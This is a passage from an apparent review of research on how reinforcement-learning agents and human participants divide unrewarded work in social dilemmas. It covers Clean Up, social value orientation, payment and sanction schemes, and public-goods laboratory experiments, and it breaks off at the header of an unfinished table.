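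Clean Up meets all three conditions, and the motive is greed, because an agent earns more by staying in the orchard when most of the others clean. In later work on reputation, Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of people. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, confirmed it for learning agents in a faster version of the game, where apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated.

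These results show that Clean Up is more like a threshold game than the linear game. A group of selfish agents could therefore be stable with some cleaning and the rest eating, but it could also get stuck with nobody cleaning, since a lone cleaner may not make any apples grow.

### Why selfish agents usually fail

In groups of selfish agents, usually nobody ends up cleaning. The selfish groups that McKee and colleagues trained had an average total score of −9.9, and those in *SocialJax* scored 0. One reason is that the benefit of cleaning is hard to discover. An untrained agent earns nothing at either the orchard or the river. To learn that cleaning leads to reward, it has to remove enough waste for apples to grow, walk to the orchard and eat an apple before another agent does. The learning algorithm must then credit that apple to actions the agent took many steps earlier. An agent already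 in the orchard gets the same reward without cleaning, so it learns to wait there.

Even after agents discover cleaning, they still have an incentive to free ride. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, made discovery easier by placing two agents on maps of 7 by 7 or 10 by 10 squares and letting them see the whole map. Ordinary selfish agents learned to clean in this setting, but they then competed for the apples and together earned less than they would have if one had cleaned and the other had harvested.

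Modifying the agents may therefore help by changing their objectives or by giving them an earlier signal of their actions' consequences. The modifications below often do both.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues borrowed their modification from behavioural economics, where Fehr and Schmidt had proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent loses reward when others are ahead of it, which the researchers compare to envy, and when it is ahead of others, which they compare to guilt. Since agents eat at different times, the comparison uses a running total of each agent's recent rewards, $e_i$, in which older rewards gradually fade. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from the reward

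$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $r_i$ is its reward from apples and fines, $\alpha$ is the strength of envy and $\beta$ the strength of guilt. The best values were 5 for envy and only 0.05 for guilt. A small value is enough for guilt because the penalty recurs at every step until the running total has faded. If the total shrinks by 2.5% per step, for example, an apple eaten by an agent that stays ahead of everyone else costs it 0.05 × 40 = 2 points in all, twice what the apple is worth.

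In Clean Up, guilt helped agents cooperate, but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently removed large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than selfish agents did. The researchers had not assigned these roles, since all five agents had the same preferences. Guilt makes cleaning more attractive because an agent can reduce its lead most quickly by making more apples grow for the others. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

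Guilt also helps with discovery, because the penalty comes while an agent is eating, long before it would notice the effects of a dirty river. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. The agents' preferences had not changed, so this is good evidence that the timing of the signal matters as well as the incentive.

Guilty agents are easy to exploit, however. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns $c$ and a free rider earns $d$, which is more than $c$. If $x$ of $N$ agents cooperate, a free rider is ahead of the group's average by $(d-c)x/N$. If guilt takes away $k$ times this lead, a free rider ends up with

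$$d - k(d-c)\frac{x}{N},$$

which is less than $c$ only if the share of cooperators exceeds $1/k$. With $k$ equal to 2, for example, more than half of the group has to be cooperating already. This fits the finding that guilt worked only when a large proportion of the agents had it.

### Groups with different preferences

McKee and colleagues asked whether it helps if the members of a group care about others to different degrees. They used a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, or SVO. It expresses a division of rewards as an angle,

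$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. The angle is 45° if they are equal and 90° if the others get everything. At 75°, the others earn on average 3.7 times as much as the agent. Each agent has a preferred angle and loses reward in proportion to the distance from it:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert.$$

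In Clean Up, the weight $w$ was 0.1. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each game. In uniform populations all agents had the same preferred angle, and in mixed populations the angles varied around an average. The equality score ranges from 0, when one agent earned everything, to 1, when all agents earned the same amount.

| Population | Average angle | Group's total score | Equality |
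|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists in the third row earned a fair amount but divided it very unequally. Each preferred that the others get the apples, but they could not all have this at once. Most seem to have supported the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples this made available. The mixed population with an average angle of 75° earned more than three times as much and shared it far more evenly.

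This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks because the researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, so the comparison with the altruists changes both the average preference and the spread. At 45°, where they trained both kinds of population, neither earned much. Among the mixed populations, the median agent earned more when the average angle was high, but a wider spread didn't reliably strengthen this effect in Clean Up.

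Differences in preferences affected who cleaned. McKee and colleagues recorded 100 games played by one successful population with an average angle of 75° and found that agents with higher angles removed more pollution, about 17 more units per game for each 10° difference. More altruistic agents also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view, which kept the orchard from running empty.

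### Letting evolution set the preferences

Hughes and colleagues had chosen the strength of guilt by trying different values. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let an evolutionary process choose instead. Each agent had a policy network, which learned during the games, and a small reward network, which converted the recent rewards of all five players into an additional reward:

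$$u_i = v^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma\!\left(W^{\mathsf T} f_i + b\right).$$

Here $f_i$ is the list of the players' recent rewards, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W$, $b$ and $v$ are the parameters that evolve. Successful networks were copied with small random changes. Depending on $W$, $b$ and $v$, an agent could be rewarded or penalised for the success of others, or unaffected by it.

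When each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured agents with high individual scores, the groups did no better in Clean Up than selfish agents, which earned close to nothing. In another version, all five players in a game used the same reward network, and selection favoured reward networks whose groups had high total scores. Selection still favoured policy networks with high individual scores. These groups did about as well as those with hand-designed inequity aversion.

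Individual reward networks also worked if cooperative agents played mostly with each other. Sorting agents this way without giving them reward networks had no effect, so the agents needed a social preference as well as suitable partners. In Clean Up, agents evolved a simple preference for others to receive rewards, whereas a related game about overharvesting required a more complex one.

Equality was unstable during training and tended to be lower than in the overharvesting game, even when the groups earned a lot. Selection on the group's total does not prevent this, because a total of 100 apples counts the same whether five agents eat 20 each or one agent eats them all.

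### Influencing other agents

The modifications so far require agents to know what the others earn. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for affecting what others do. Agent $k$ compares the probabilities of agent $j$'s next action, given what $k$ has just done, with the average probabilities over everything $k$ might have done. The influence reward is the difference between the two, added up over the other agents:

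$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose $j$ walks to the orchard with probability 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if $k$ stands still, and $k$ moves half of the time. On average $j$ goes with probability 0.5, so when $k$ moves, its influence on $j$ is 0.53 bits. If $j$ ignored $k$, the influence would be zero.

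In the most successful version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its influence from these predictions. Groups of these agents scored 392 in Clean Up, compared with 89 for selfish agents and 275 for inequity-averse ones. A version with direct access to the other agents' policies scored 190, and one based on messages scored 166.

In one high-scoring group, a single agent received the influence reward. It learned to move only when going for an apple and to stand still otherwise, while other agents cleaned the river. An agent cleaning the river could see the influential agent but not the whole orchard, so it could tell from that agent's stillness that no apples had grown yet.

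Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, since an agent could affect others by getting in their way. This is less of a problem with messages, because an agent that learns only from its own apples can ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that were influenced more by messages earned more, with a correlation of 0.67.

### Paying other agents to clean

Yang and colleagues kept the agents selfish but let them reward each other. Besides its policy, each agent learned a rule for giving incentives to the others, based on what it saw and what they did. Agent $j$'s total reward was its own apples plus the incentives it received. An ordinary learning algorithm has trouble learning such a rule, because rewarding an agent for cleaning changes that agent's behaviour only after it has learned from the reward, which may take many games.

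Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), takes this delay into account. The agents play a game and update their policies using the payments. They then play again with the new policies, and each payer adjusts its payment rule to increase the number of apples it gets in this second game, minus a charge for the payments. If $\eta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s payment rule, $\hat\theta_j$ the updated policy of agent $j$, and $J_i$ the expected reward that $i$ gets from the game, the direction of the adjustment before the charge is

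$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\right)^{\mathsf T} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i .$$

The first factor is how the payment rule affects what the other agent learns, and the second is how that learning affects the payer's apples.

In the two-agent version of Clean Up, one agent became the cleaner, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they scored close to agents trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. They did better than inequity-averse agents and selfish agents, including selfish agents that had an ordinary "give a reward" action.

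Yang and colleagues tested which actions the harvester rewarded by pairing it with scripted agents at several points in training. For much of training, it gave more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the beam and missing. Late in training, when the partner it was training with hardly ever missed, it began to reward misses too. The roles could also lapse temporarily, as in one run where an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while and then resumed.

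In this division of labour, the harvester compensates the cleaner with rewards but doesn't hand over any apples. The penalty for giving rewards affects only how the harvester updates its rule for giving them, and its score in the game stays the same. A cleaner may therefore receive large rewards during learning and still have almost no apples.

### Faster training and recent results

The early experiments needed a lot of computing time, which limited how many rewards researchers could compare. *SocialJax* runs Clean Up entirely on a graphics processor and trains agents roughly 50 to 140 times faster than the earlier implementation. Guo and colleagues used it to vary how much of each reward the agents shared. An agent is rewarded only for its own apples at a ratio of 0, and equally for everyone's at a ratio of 1. With seven agents and a ratio of 0.5, an agent that eats an apple keeps a quarter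 of the reward, and each of the others gets an eighth.

| Value of another agent's apple relative to one's own | Return in Clean Up |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 970 |

Agents with a fully shared reward earned little more than half as much as those at 0.5. Selfishness can't explain the difference, and neither can a lack of cleaning, since they cleaned about 110 tiles compared with 107 at the best ratio. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully shared reward makes learning harder, because each agent receives the same reward whoever earned it and can't easily tell whether its own actions helped. Some agents may then learn to do very little. Results for intermediate ratios varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 340 at 0.5, but their advantage over full sharing is large.

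Guo and colleagues also trained groups in which every agent had the same SVO. Returns were close to zero at 22.5°, 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. Groups can do well in Clean Up without a mixture of preferences, as long as all their members care enough about others. This makes it more likely that McKee and colleagues' best population owed much of its success to its high average angle. But uniform altruists did far better in *SocialJax* than in the earlier study, so the two versions of the game differ too much for these results to confirm that explanation.

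Other recent work has concentrated on fairness. In the version of Clean Up used in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), two of the four agents started near the orchard and two near the river. When the agents learned to maximise the group's total reward, one that started near the orchard monopolised the apples, and one that started near the river mostly cleaned. The paper proposes adjusting the direction of learning when fairness and efficiency conflict. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) both combine altruism with a preference for equal division, since altruism alone can leave one agent doing all the work.

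### Fixed cleaners and changing ones

Fixed roles are common in these experiments. Two guilty agents out of five did most of the cleaning, and in a pair that could pay each other, one agent did most of it. The roles were extreme when Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the group's total, with at least one agent earning nothing in every solution that scored more than 20 points.

The layout of the game gives groups some reason to avoid frequent job changes. Removing waste has the same effect whichever agent does it, but an agent has to walk each time it changes jobs. If the walk takes 15 steps, an agent that changes jobs every 100 steps spends 15% of its time walking, while one that changes once, halfway through a 1,000-step game, spends only 1.5%. Two agents could therefore share the work equally by swapping jobs in the middle of a game, and the group would lose very little time.

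None of these experiments compared fixed cleaners with a deliberate rotation. The closest evidence comes from McKee and colleagues' mixed populations, whose agents moved between the orchard and the river during a game. The high equality of the best mixed populations also suggests that cleaning didn't prevent agents from harvesting. But the agents may have responded to the state of the orchard without keeping track of whose turn it was.

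As in the simulated kitchens, a measure based on totals for a whole game would not show whether agents take turns. In *OpenSocialJax*, a version of the game for language-model agents, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all the cleaning. If two of five agents each do half the cleaning, the number is 2. If all five clean equally, it is 5, whether they clean at the same time or take turns.

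### Cooperation built into the reward

One can object that the agents in these simulations, like those in the abstract games with added rewards, cooperate because their designers rewarded them for it. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), in which the agents' policies are computer programs, similarly notes that the cooperation in its results comes from optimising the agents jointly and isn't an equilibrium among selfish individuals.

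The objection is right about how selfish agents would behave. Inequity-averse agents don't show that selfish learners can solve Clean Up, and they remain vulnerable to any selfish agent that joins them. Evolution also depends on the designer, since a social preference evolved only when the researchers selected reward networks for the group's success or matched cooperative agents with each other.

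The experiments with payments come closest to an answer, because each agent learns to pay others in ways that increase its own apple harvest. But the designers supplied the means of payment and a learning method that accounts for how others will respond, and the recipients couldn't refuse to be influenced. The experiments are evidence that selfish agents can divide the work if they have a way to compensate each other, which the basic game doesn't give them.

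Concern for others was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents with a preference for equal rewards earned almost nothing in McKee and colleagues' experiments, envy didn't help in Clean Up, and guilt stopped working when it came too late. None of these preferences directly rewarded cleaning the river, so the agents still had to discover that cleaning would satisfy them.

The designers did not specify who would clean. The five guilty agents had the same reward function, and so did the uniform altruists, yet both groups divided into agents that mostly cleaned and agents that mostly ate. When the designers gave agents different preferences, the more altruistic ones cleaned more, so their roles partly reflect those initial differences. The strongest evidence that agents learn to specialise therefore comes from the groups whose members began with identical preferences.

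## Simulations of roles nobody wants: how sanctions produce a division of labour

In several of the Clean Up experiments, agents split into cleaners and eaters, but only after the designers had given them some concern for others or a way to reward each other. Otherwise each agent prefers that someone else clean. The same dilemma arises in any group where some necessary jobs bring no reward. If a village needs both hunters and guards, but only hunters bring home food, every selfish learner will hunt, and nobody will guard the food from raiders.

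Dividing labour is difficult here because the jobs are rewarded unequally. Learners can specialise without much help when every job is rewarded. For example, Murciano and Zamora (1997) proposed a simple reinforcement-learning method with which identical agents that couldn't communicate learned to specialise in a gathering task.

### When every job pays

Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Individual specialization in multi-task environments with multiagent reinforcement learners*, studied a grid world with two jobs. Agents carried resources from a first area to a second, and then from the second to a third. Each agent learned independently and earned its own reward for every delivery, whichever job it was doing. If an agent does the first job $t_1$ times and the second $t_2$ times, its specialisation is

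$$S = \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{t_1 + t_2}.$$

An agent that does both jobs equally often scores 0 for specialisation, and one that does the first job 90 times and the second 10 times scores 0.8. The counts covered 1,000 games with random starting positions, so an agent with a high score had kept to the same job from game to game. On an 8-by-8 grid, two agents shared both jobs evenly, while six agents specialised more.

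Gasparrini and colleagues illustrate this trend with individual simulations but don't report its size. The trend was clearer with an actor-critic method than with deep Q-learning, in which all agents reduced their random exploration on the same schedule. The Q-learners therefore became predictable at the same time, and the total reward fell until they adjusted to each other.

These agents needed no sanctions, because specialists in either job earned a reward. If the first job had earned no reward, a selfish agent would have had no reason to keep doing it, even though the second job depended on it.

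### A village of hunters, cleaners and soldiers

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, examined this harder case. In their main game, settlement maintenance, 100 agents occupy a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around, and each interacts with its eight neighbours. At every step, an agent chooses one of four roles:

| Role | What the agent earns | What it does for its neighbours |
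|---|---|---|
| Forager | Some food, whatever the others do | Nothing |
| Hunter | Up to 6, but only if enough neighbours also hunt | Helps other hunters succeed |
| Cleaner | Nothing | Stops waste from building up |
| Soldier | Nothing | Protects their food from raiders |

Waste accumulates on every square up to a maximum, and an agent's earnings fall by the amount of waste on its square. Raiders attack each square with a fixed probability and take everything the agent has earned, unless a soldier is nearby. The researchers varied the maximum waste and the probability of attack to create five environments, from one with neither problem to one with severe waste and constant raids.

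Each agent is a simple Q-learner that keeps one value for each role, with no states and no weight on future rewards.

Sanctions come between earning food and learning from it. A table gives an amount $s_{k\ell}$ for every pair of roles. If the amount is positive, an agent in role $k$ gives that much to each neighbour in role $\ell$. If it is negative, the agent takes that much from the neighbour. When everyone can afford the transfers, an agent $i$ with role $\rho_i$ ends the step with

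$$r_i' = r_i + \sum_{j} \left( s_{\rho_j \rho_i} - s_{\rho_i \rho_j} \right),$$

where the sum runs over its eight neighbours. Transfers neither create nor destroy food, and an agent with nothing can neither give nor lose any.

Yaman and colleagues call the whole table a social norm. The agents learn which role to choose, but they don't learn to reward or punish. Every agent applies the same table automatically, and the table comes from a slower process that stands for cultural evolution. It starts with random amounts. The computer changes some amounts, or adds or deletes a rule, and lets a group learn its roles under the new table. It keeps the change if it improves the score

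$$F = R - \lambda \times (\text{number of rules}),$$

where $R$ is the group's average payoff and $\lambda$ is a penalty for complexity. The researchers justify the penalty by arguing that children and newcomers find simple norms easier to learn. They repeated the process 30 times in each environment.

### How a payment changes which role pays best

In the environment with severe waste and no raids, one evolved norm had hunters take 1.45 from each foraging neighbour and give 0.60 to each cleaning neighbour. In a hypothetical case, hunting yields 6 before waste and transfers, and all of an agent's neighbours hunt, except perhaps for one cleaner.

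| Neighbours who already clean | Cleaning, no sanctions | Hunting, no sanctions | Cleaning, with the norm | Hunting, with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6, falling to 0 as waste builds up | 4.80 | 6, falling to 0 as waste builds up |
| One | 0 | 6 | 4.20 | 5.40 |

Without sanctions, an agent never earns more by cleaning than by hunting. With sanctions, an agent in the first row does better by cleaning once waste has cut its income from hunting below 4.80. In the second row, hunting is still better, so the norm gives agents no incentive to become a second cleaner where one is enough.

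If each hunter pays a cleaner $s$, a cleaner with eight hunting neighbours earns as much as each of them when $8s = 6 - s$, or $s = 0.67$. Above 0.75, even an unnecessary second cleaner would earn more than a hunter. In the ten norms that Yaman and colleagues list for this environment with the highest complexity penalty, the payment was always between 0.57 and 0.64. In four of the ten, cleaners took the food from hunters, which counts as punishment in the model. In the others, hunters gave it to them, which counts as reward. The same amount is transferred either way.

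The rule about foragers solves a separate problem. Hunting yields more than foraging, but only if at least five neighbouring agents hunt at once, so selfish learners all settle on foraging. Suppose foraging yields 3 and each forager must give 0.56 to any hunter next to it, as in one of the evolved norms. A lone hunter surrounded by eight foragers catches nothing but receives 8 × 0.56 = 4.48, so it earns more than a forager even before there are enough hunters to succeed. The transfers stop once everyone hunts. Some of the evolved transfers were as small as 0.03, however, which would give a lone hunter only 0.24, so in those cases random exploration probably accounted for much of the shift to hunting.

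The simplest norms combined the rules that each environment required:

| Environment | An evolved norm | Typical number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| No waste, no raids | Foragers give hunters 2.21 | 1 |
| Severe waste | Hunters take 1.45 from foragers and give cleaners 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Constant raids | Hunters take 1.76 from foragers and give soldiers 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Moderate waste and raids | Hunters take 2.28 from foragers and give cleaners 0.57 and soldiers 0.42 | 3 |

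The agents' learned roles followed the same pattern. With no waste or raids, all of them hunted and earned the maximum of 6. Some became cleaners when there was waste, and some became soldiers when there were raids. One cleaner serves nine squares including its own, so a village with severe waste needs at least 12 of them. The cleaners and soldiers were spread out, with little overlap between the areas they served, although no agent could see the whole grid.

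### Comparison with selfish and altruistic groups

Yaman and colleagues compared these groups with four others. Selfish agents learned in the same way but without sanctions. Altruists learned from their neighbours' average payoff instead of their own, and a third kind gave equal weight to both. In the fourth comparison, the agents did not learn. Instead, a genetic algorithm searched directly for the best arrangement of roles, which gave an upper bound on the group's payoff.

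Groups with sanctions came closest to this bound, followed by the two kinds of altruistic group and then by selfish agents. Altruistic groups may have done worse than groups with sanctions because an altruist's reward depends on eight neighbours, whose payoffs also depend on agents farther away, so it is a poor measure of the altruist's own choice. A payment for cleaning, by contrast, goes directly to the agent that cleans.

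The comparison is biased towards sanctions, though, because evolution had fitted each norm to its environment over many trials, while the altruists' preferences were fixed in advance. The norms were also fitted to a particular learning rate. When Yaman and colleagues raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the norms, most groups did worse, perhaps because agents committed to poor roles too early. Norms that evolved with the higher rate worked about as well as the originals.

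A second game, common pasture, replaced the village with grazing land. Agents could graze greedily, graze considerately or work to make the grass grow faster, which earned nothing by itself. Grass that had disappeared completely never grew back. Selfish agents all became greedy grazers and soon destroyed the pasture. With sanctions, groups found ways to graze sustainably. Even when work had no effect on the grass, some agents became workers. They were useful because they weren't grazing, so the others were in effect rewarding them for staying off the land.

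Removing the complexity penalty had little effect on payoffs in the village, but it led to norms with many more rules. In the environment with no waste or raids, the average norm had more than eight rules, although one was enough. The penalty was harmful in two versions of the pasture, where only 4 of 30 runs in one and 7 of 30 in the other found a norm that preserved the grass. Apparently, a bad norm with few rules can prevent a run from reaching a good norm with more.

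### Learning a norm from other agents' sanctions

Agents in the village never decide whom to sanction, but the deep reinforcement learners in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) do. They could fire a beam at nearby agents. A first hit froze the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from it and removed it from the game for another 25. Every agent had access to a public record of these sanctions and of the occasions when an agent could have fired but didn't.

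Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish what it was seeing. The agent received an extra reward $\alpha$ for punishing when the classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty $\beta$ for punishing when it didn't. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the reward. This gave agents a motive to punish what others punished, without any built-in idea of which behaviour was wrong.

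The first of the two test games was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grew only if the group cleaned one kind more than the other. In the second game, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more common it was. In both games, the group had to agree on a single project and persuade its members to work. Agents took on the colour of their latest work and tended to turn grey after eating, so others could recognise likely free riders.

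Groups with the classifier concentrated more on one project and earned more reward than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement came from a change in how agents used punishment. In the berry game, agents had a stronger incentive to plant the dominant colour, because free riders and those who planted another colour were more likely to be punished.

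Vinitsky and colleagues also tested variants of the method in the Clean Up game. When agents learned only from sanctions they had witnessed themselves, they still did better than ordinary learners but not as well as with the public record. Making the reward and the penalty equal reduced the group's return slightly. The largest change came when the classifier kept learning throughout training instead of being frozen early, which made the return rise quickly and then collapse. This may be because once agents stop free riding, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as punishable.

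In the berry game, the norm led agents towards the same work, which that game rewards. In the village model, however, the size of a sanction depends on both agents' roles, so one norm can sustain hunters, cleaners and soldiers at the same time.

### Who pays for enforcement

Sanctions are themselves a public good. In the worked example, a cleaner receives 0.60 from each of eight hunters. If one hunter refused to pay, it would keep its 0.60, and the cleaner would still receive 4.20 and probably keep cleaning. But if all eight refused, the cleaner would have no income. Economists call refusing to pay second-order free riding, because those who refuse benefit from the enforcement of cooperation without contributing to it.

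Yaman and colleagues rule it out by making sanctions compulsory. They assume a second norm that requires everyone to enforce the first, and support this assumption with evidence that people reward and punish each other even when doing so leaves them worse off. Taking food from foragers needs less explanation, since the hunters benefit from it. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, punishing takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the designers use the added reward to make up for this. Neither model therefore explains why selfish agents would enforce a norm when doing so leaves them worse off.

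One solution is to make enforcement a separate job. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, developed an evolutionary model of how specialised enforcers can emerge. But even reliable enforcement doesn't always fill every role. *The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional division of labour on a tree network* models work that passes from a first group to others along branching chains. With sanctions on defectors, the model still has an equilibrium in which everyone in the first group defects.

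### Harmful norms

The mechanism that makes cleaning attractive can make a useless or harmful role equally attractive. Suppose again that foraging earns 3 and hunting earns 6 when at least five neighbours hunt, with no waste or raids. If a norm requires hunters to give 1 to each foraging neighbour, a forager among eight hunters earns 11, while a hunter next to it earns 5. Agents therefore switch to foraging until hunting fails, and everyone ends up with 3 instead of 6. A lone hunter would then earn nothing, so no agent has a reason to switch back.

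Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory sanctions can steer learning in any direction. Good norms emerge in their simulations because the evolutionary process keeps only norms that raise the group's average payoff.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have no such filter. Half of them earned twice as much from red berries as from other colours, and half earned twice as much from green ones, so none preferred blue. Yet some groups settled on blue because agents happened to plant it early in training and the classifier then reinforced the habit. Blue was still better than no agreement, but every agent would have earned at least as much if the group had chosen red or green. The researchers warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

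Selecting norms by the average payoff doesn't prevent unfairness either, since transfers leave the average unchanged. In the ten norms listed for the village with constant raids, soldiers received between 0.19 and 0.34 from each hunter. With eight hunting neighbours, a soldier paid 0.25 by each earns 2, while each hunter keeps 5.75. Cleaners did much better, probably because a cleaner who goes hunting can earn well until the waste builds up. A soldier who goes hunting without protection loses everything at once, so a small payment is enough to keep it guarding.

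### Fixed roles or turns

Agents in the village can change roles at every step, but they settle into stable ones. They all start with the same abilities and learning rule, so chance and position determine who becomes a soldier. Yaman and colleagues suggest that their model could be used to study how social classes form. If nine neighbouring agents instead took turns guarding, and the other eight always hunted successfully, each would earn 5.33 on average and the group's total would not fall.

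Agents in this model have almost no chance to discover such a rotation. They don't remember whose turn it was, and the sanctions depend only on current roles, so a norm can't reward an agent for guarding after a long rest. The stable roles are therefore partly a product of the design, and we can't tell from the simulations whether learners with more memory would prefer to take turns.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, the colours create some pressure to share the work. An agent that has just eaten may turn grey, which makes it a target in groups that punish free riders, and it can regain an approved colour by working. Such a norm discourages a permanent split between workers and eaters, but agents still need a common signal to coordinate their turns. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) models norms as correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends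 an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring it. If the signal named a different agent each day, a group could rotate its worst job without agents having to remember who did it last.

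## Laboratory experiments with people

People often cooperate in public-goods games without the added rewards that learning agents needed. Experimenters pay participants in cash according to the same payoff formulas, so a purely selfish person has the same reasons to free ride as a selfish agent. Most participants still contribute something, at least at first.

### How much people give

In *Public Goods*, Ledyard (1993) surveyed the early experiments and illustrated them with a simple design. Four students receive $5 each and can put any part of it in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them, so each dollar returns only 50 cents to the student who gave it. Typically, some students give everything, some give nothing and others give part of their money, and the total is 40–60% of the maximum.

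Later experiments found similar results. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West pooled data from 237 linear games with a total of 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49% of the endowment in the first round and then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At that rate, they would be about 27% by the tenth round.

The averages don't show how much results differ between games. In a 1984 experiment that Ledyard describes in detail, Isaac, Walker and Thomas varied the group size and the return per token (the marginal per capita return). Participants knew in advance that they would play ten rounds.

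| Return per token | Average in groups of 4 | Average in groups of 10 | Round 1, both sizes | Round 10, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19% | 33% | 43% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 59% | 60% | 57% |

Contributions fell by more than half when the return was low but hardly changed when it was high. A selfish player would give nothing in either case, but keeping a token gains the player only 0.25 tokens at the higher return, compared with 0.70 at the lower one. At the lower return, larger groups gave more. A token contributed in a group of ten was worth 3 tokens to the group, compared with 1.2 in a group of four, so people may have considered the benefit to others as well as their own loss.

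People who had taken part in a similar experiment before gave less than newcomers, 37% on average compared with 47%. In later experiments with groups of 40 and 100, neither repetition nor raising the return from 0.30 to 0.75 significantly changed contributions. Contributions dropped significantly only when the return was as low as 0.03.

People are much more likely to contribute when they can talk first. In a one-round game with groups of eight, 31% of people contributed without communication and 71% did when they could discuss the decision. Ledyard notes that one might expect talk to matter less in a game like this than in one with a threshold, because the players have nothing to coordinate and each still earns more by free riding, whatever the others promise.

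### Starting again

People may give less over time because they learn that free riding pays. Or they may know this from the start, cooperate early to encourage others, and stop as the end approaches. Andreoni (1988) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Free Ride?*. Each participant had 50 tokens and played in a group of five, where each contributed token returned half a token to every member. "Partners" stayed in the same group for ten rounds. "Strangers" were randomly regrouped every round, so they had little to gain by encouraging others.

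| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners: average contribution | 24.1 | 18.4 | 5.8 |
| Strangers: average contribution | 25.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 |
| Partners who gave nothing | 17% | 33% | 70% |
| Strangers who gave nothing | 15% | 15% | 43% |

If people cooperated for strategic reasons, Partners should have given more than Strangers. In fact they gave less in every round.

After the tenth round of the second session, Andreoni unexpectedly announced that the game would start again. Partners' average contribution returned to within 0.2 tokens of its level in round 1, although the restart gave those who had learned to free ride no reason to contribute more. It then stayed close to its original course for the three further rounds that the budget allowed. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 two rounds later.

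This restart effect is hard to explain if people had simply learned that free riding earns them more money, though only 15 Partners, in three groups, took part in the restart. The comparison between Partners and Strangers is less reliable. In *Partners and strangers revisited*, Croson (1996) repeated the experiment and also found results that simple learning couldn't explain, but these were compatible with strategic play. Andreoni and Croson later compared the two experiments, whose results conflicted. Across 27 linear-game experiments with 711 groups in total, people in fixed groups contributed more on average, so Andreoni's finding that Partners give less doesn't seem to hold in general.

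### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Average contributions don't show whether everyone behaves in roughly the same way or the group contains different kinds of people. To find out, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students play the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

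One randomly chosen member of each group contributed according to their table, and the other three contributed the amounts from their first decisions. Any entry in the table could therefore cost a student money. The game had only one round, so nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish student would have filled the table with zeros.

| Pattern in the table | Students | Average first decision |
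|---|---|---|
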